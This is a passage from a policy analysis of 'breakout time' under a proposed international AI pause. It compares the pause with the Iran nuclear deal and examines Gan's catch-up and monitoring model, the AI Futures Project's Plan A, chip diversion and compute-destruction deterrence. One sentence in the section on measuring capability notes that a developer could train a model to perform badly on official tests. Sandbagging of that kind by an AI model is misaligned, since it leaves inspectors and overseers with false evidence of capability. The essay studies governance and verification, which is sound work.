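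The proposal would also require governments to undo some recent progress by deleting the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, because its author believes that leading developers are only one to two years from full self-improvement. But nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, and the author estimates that these models are six to eight months behind the leaders. On these figures, deleting every stronger model would raise the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months, which is possibly less than two years and in any case less than three. The breakout time might be even shorter, because the engineers would remember how they had built the deleted models.

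Tighter limits on chips would have to supply the rest. The author suggests that permitting GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as safe as permitting a weaker model with twice as many. The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority running the pause might order companies to delete their strongest permitted model. This is logical, but companies would be hard to persuade because they would have less certainty than Iran, which knew how many centrifuges it could keep.

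### Does only AI speed up near the end?

The author wants a wide margin partly because AI progress accelerates. Developers use each model to help build the next, whereas having 25 pounds of enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich another 25. A second weapon's worth does take as much work as the first, but raising the enrichment level gets easier as the level rises. By the time a plant's uranium reaches 20 per cent, the plant has done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

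*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a similar pattern for AI, in which a leading country at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the paper's capability scale and 3 months to cover the second.

So the Iran deal's negotiators also faced a process that speeds up near the end. They could calculate by how much, because enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster and a formula gives the whole curve. AI has no such formula, or even an agreed unit of progress, so whether the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI is quicker than the fifth before it depends on how progress is measured. A wider margin is justified, but the better reason for it is that nobody can measure how far along a developer is.

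### How a follower catches up

Gan, an economist, considers two countries that have agreed to pause. One leads by six months, and the other secretly carries on. Gan models how long the follower would need to reach the level where the leader stopped.

The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research goes at a constant speed:

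catch-up time = ln(1 + initial diffusion / own research) / share of the gap closed by diffusion each month

Suppose the gap is 100 points. The follower at first gains about 13.2 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. The gain from diffusion shrinks with the gap, to 6.6 points a month when 50 points remain and almost nothing near the end, while the gain from research stays at 3.4. Catching up therefore takes ln(1 + 13.2/3.4) / 0.132, or about 12 months, rather than the 6 months it would take at the initial pace.

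In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its AI improves and as it gets more chips. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The gap between the two countries stays the same while both comply, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips. Its catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months if it starts cheating immediately to 5.74 months if it waits two years.

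### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan then asks whether both countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each possible outcome has a value for each country: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 for a country that secretly advances and gets away with it. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent:

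0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, the best monitoring this would buy would take 18 months on average to discover a secret programme.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest average time to discovery that still deters (months) | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
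| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

The limit comes at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. The model stops there because a follower that began cheating any later would not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never reach an agreement.

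At the start of the pause, discovering a secret programme takes 31 months on average, but the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. Such an agreement would fail the test that breakout time should exceed the time to detect, decide and act. Gan's agreement can still work because it relies on deterrence, which only requires that cheating not be worth the risk. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to discover a secret programme in about 5 months on average, and neither country would pay for monitoring nearly that good.

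Gan's dates look too optimistic for a government that thinks its survival is at stake, because it would hardly accept a 68 per cent chance of failure.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumed

Gan wrote the paper with the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* agreement in mind and took several inputs from that group's judgements, including the six-month lag and the 12 months the follower needs to catch up. Gan chose the rate of diffusion to fit these two figures, so the 12 months is an assumption. The model's result is the fall to 5.74 months.

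Gan says there is no evidence for the values the two countries place on survival and on control of AI. The cost of monitoring is also invented. The table shows how far the last month in which cooperation is possible moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
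| The leader needs 2 months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries also carry out the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed progress takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

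Rivals with equal resources are the hardest case. A follower that has the leader's computing power but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so an agreement would need cheaper monitoring before it could start. Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less risky and therefore more valuable to both countries.

The result depends even more on what counts as losing the race. Gan treats the leader's position as lost once the follower passes it. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the halted leader after 12 months. But it then has nobody to copy, and its own research goes at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The 12 months would matter only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps for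 military reasons.

### Secret projects under Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In its scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Until the pause, the two countries let AI improve mainly by adding chips and hold back new methods, because inspectors can count chips but methods spread easily to secret projects. The group does not want to stop AI for good, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

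The plan relies on finding nearly all existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of them. The group also estimated that a skilled Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

Recent chip smuggling is a reason for some caution. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, or roughly 2 to 11 per cent of all AI computing power sold by then. The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, since smugglers had to evade only one government's controls, and under the deal both governments would be looking. Still, the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times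 the bottom, even though people have been trying to trace these chips for years.

A small secret project would be slow. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow the final acceleration of AI by a factor of about 6 (range 3.5 to 8). In 2025 OpenAI had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power. A secret project with half a per cent would have a twentieth of that share, so it would be about ten times slower than a developer with OpenAI's share. If such a developer needed a year, the secret project would need about ten years, assuming equally good methods.

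Gan's follower seems to contradict this, because it catches up in a year even though its own research is no better than what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce. The difference is again in the end point, since a small project can reach a halted leader's level fairly quickly by copying but needs chips to go further.

### Destroying the chips

Plan A expresses more concern about the deal collapsing. One author estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and about a 20 per cent chance that a secret project overtakes it. If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more chips than before and could race much faster than if they had never made a deal.

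One proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would run only while they received encrypted messages from the rival country. If either side broke the deal, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centres, and both would go back to a smaller store of chips set aside in advance.

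Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already suggested that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Under Plan A, states would agree to make such sabotage easy. The plan resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, which would have spread bomb-material plants among the major powers. In the response test, Plan A is meant to cut the time needed to act to hours.

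But the extra chips also shorten the breakout time. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table shows how this growth would shorten a final acceleration that would otherwise have taken a year. Davidson uses a speed-up of 5 for each tenfold increase in chips. The other rows use the group's central estimate and the ends of its range.

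| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in chips | If the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 figures come from extrapolating a rough estimate over a ten-thousandfold increase, and some experiments would surely take longer than an afternoon no matter how many chips a developer had. But even if restarting took a month, governments would have very little time to check the evidence.

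Davidson doubts that either country could reliably detect a violation and destroy the other's chips within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here that fear would discourage the innocent side from enforcing the deal. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would lose its own. China would probably also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot industry, or the violator could quickly rebuild. China would have another reason to hesitate, because its computing power would be over half that of the United States in 2040 but only a tenth after both went back to their stores.

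This is a serious objection, because governments have often been slow to act even when acting required much smaller sacrifices. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm like the American assessment of Iraq in 2002 could then destroy much of two economies before anyone checked it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing in detail how to make chips visible and destroy them, but including no real procedures for making decisions. This is a large omission when the response has to happen within days.

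Davidson's alternative is to stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If computing power stayed constant, the catch-up time in Gan's model would not shrink. But secret projects could steal the new methods more easily than they could acquire chips, and Davidson is not sure which approach is safer. He would start by limiting chips, since governments could add more later but would find it very hard to scrap valuable data centres. Starting with that limit seems right, at least until someone has shown that a country can verify a violation within days.

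### How much notice to leave

A country might also leave an agreement openly. Finke recommends a five-year agreement with a right to withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occur. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest builders have needed about four months to build one, so members that gave notice at once would be free to train larger models by the time the data centre was ready.

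Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements whose notice periods Finke cites. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Members want a short notice period when they need to respond to an outsider, but a long one when they worry that another member will leave. A departing member with 100,000 chips in a working data centre would need nearly five months after its notice expired to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's. If it did not start early, the other members would have almost nine months from the announcement to respond, or about four and a half if the departing member had a site like Colossus 2.

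The same rule could weaken deterrence in Gan's model, which assumes that a country can restart its programme as soon as it catches the other side cheating. If it first had to wait four months, cooperation would be possible only until about month 4 of the pause, instead of month 18.9. An agreement could avoid this by waiving the notice period for a country responding to a proven violation, though the two sides might then argue about whether a violation had been proven.

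### A finish line nobody can measure

All these estimates need a definition of dangerous AI, or of a decisive lead, that rival governments would accept. Finke points out that a developer who tried could get around any specified level of capability. Governments might also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. A developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests, and inspectors can test a model only after someone has built it.

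Nuclear inspectors also rely on a convention, the IAEA's significant quantity (8 kg for plutonium), even though experts still disagree about how much material a weapon needs. Governments could likewise agree on capability thresholds for AI and revise them, since companies already use such thresholds in their own safety policies. AI thresholds would be harder to check, though. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, whereas two honest laboratories could disagree about whether the same AI is able to help someone make a biological weapon.

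Finke and many others would therefore limit the amount of computation in a training run, which inspectors can estimate, and accept this as an imperfect substitute. Gan instead asks only when one country would overtake another, so no one has to say what is dangerous. Inspectors would still have to compare the two countries' AI, though, and the answer gives no information about a country that is already ahead.

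### A treaty target, a warning or a planning range

The Iran deal's one-year target worked as a treaty goal because negotiators could turn it into a number of centrifuges and a weight of uranium, and both governments could check the same arithmetic. An AI target of two or three years would not translate into a number of chips in the same way, because that number would depend on how fast methods improve, where the finish line is set and what developers had kept secret. Two governments could accept the target and honestly disagree about whether they were meeting it.

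Breakout time would be more useful as a warning indicator, because changes in it are easier to estimate than its level. If analysts have misjudged the starting capability of both countries, much of the error will be the same in this year's estimate as in last year's. In Gan's model, doubling the length of the full-speed period leaves the catch-up time after two years almost unchanged, at 5.8 months instead of 5.74. The indicator would still miss a secret discovery that made training much cheaper, so a steady reading should provide only limited reassurance.

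For now, restart time is best used as a planning range. Governments could estimate how quickly a violator might succeed with the fastest plausible methods and some hidden chips, and check whether their inspectors and ministers could respond in that time. The treaty itself would limit things inspectors can count, such as chips and the size of training runs, and require the parties to review those limits regularly. If computing power kept growing as Gan assumes, the catch-up time would have fallen by nearly two months by a first review six months into the pause.
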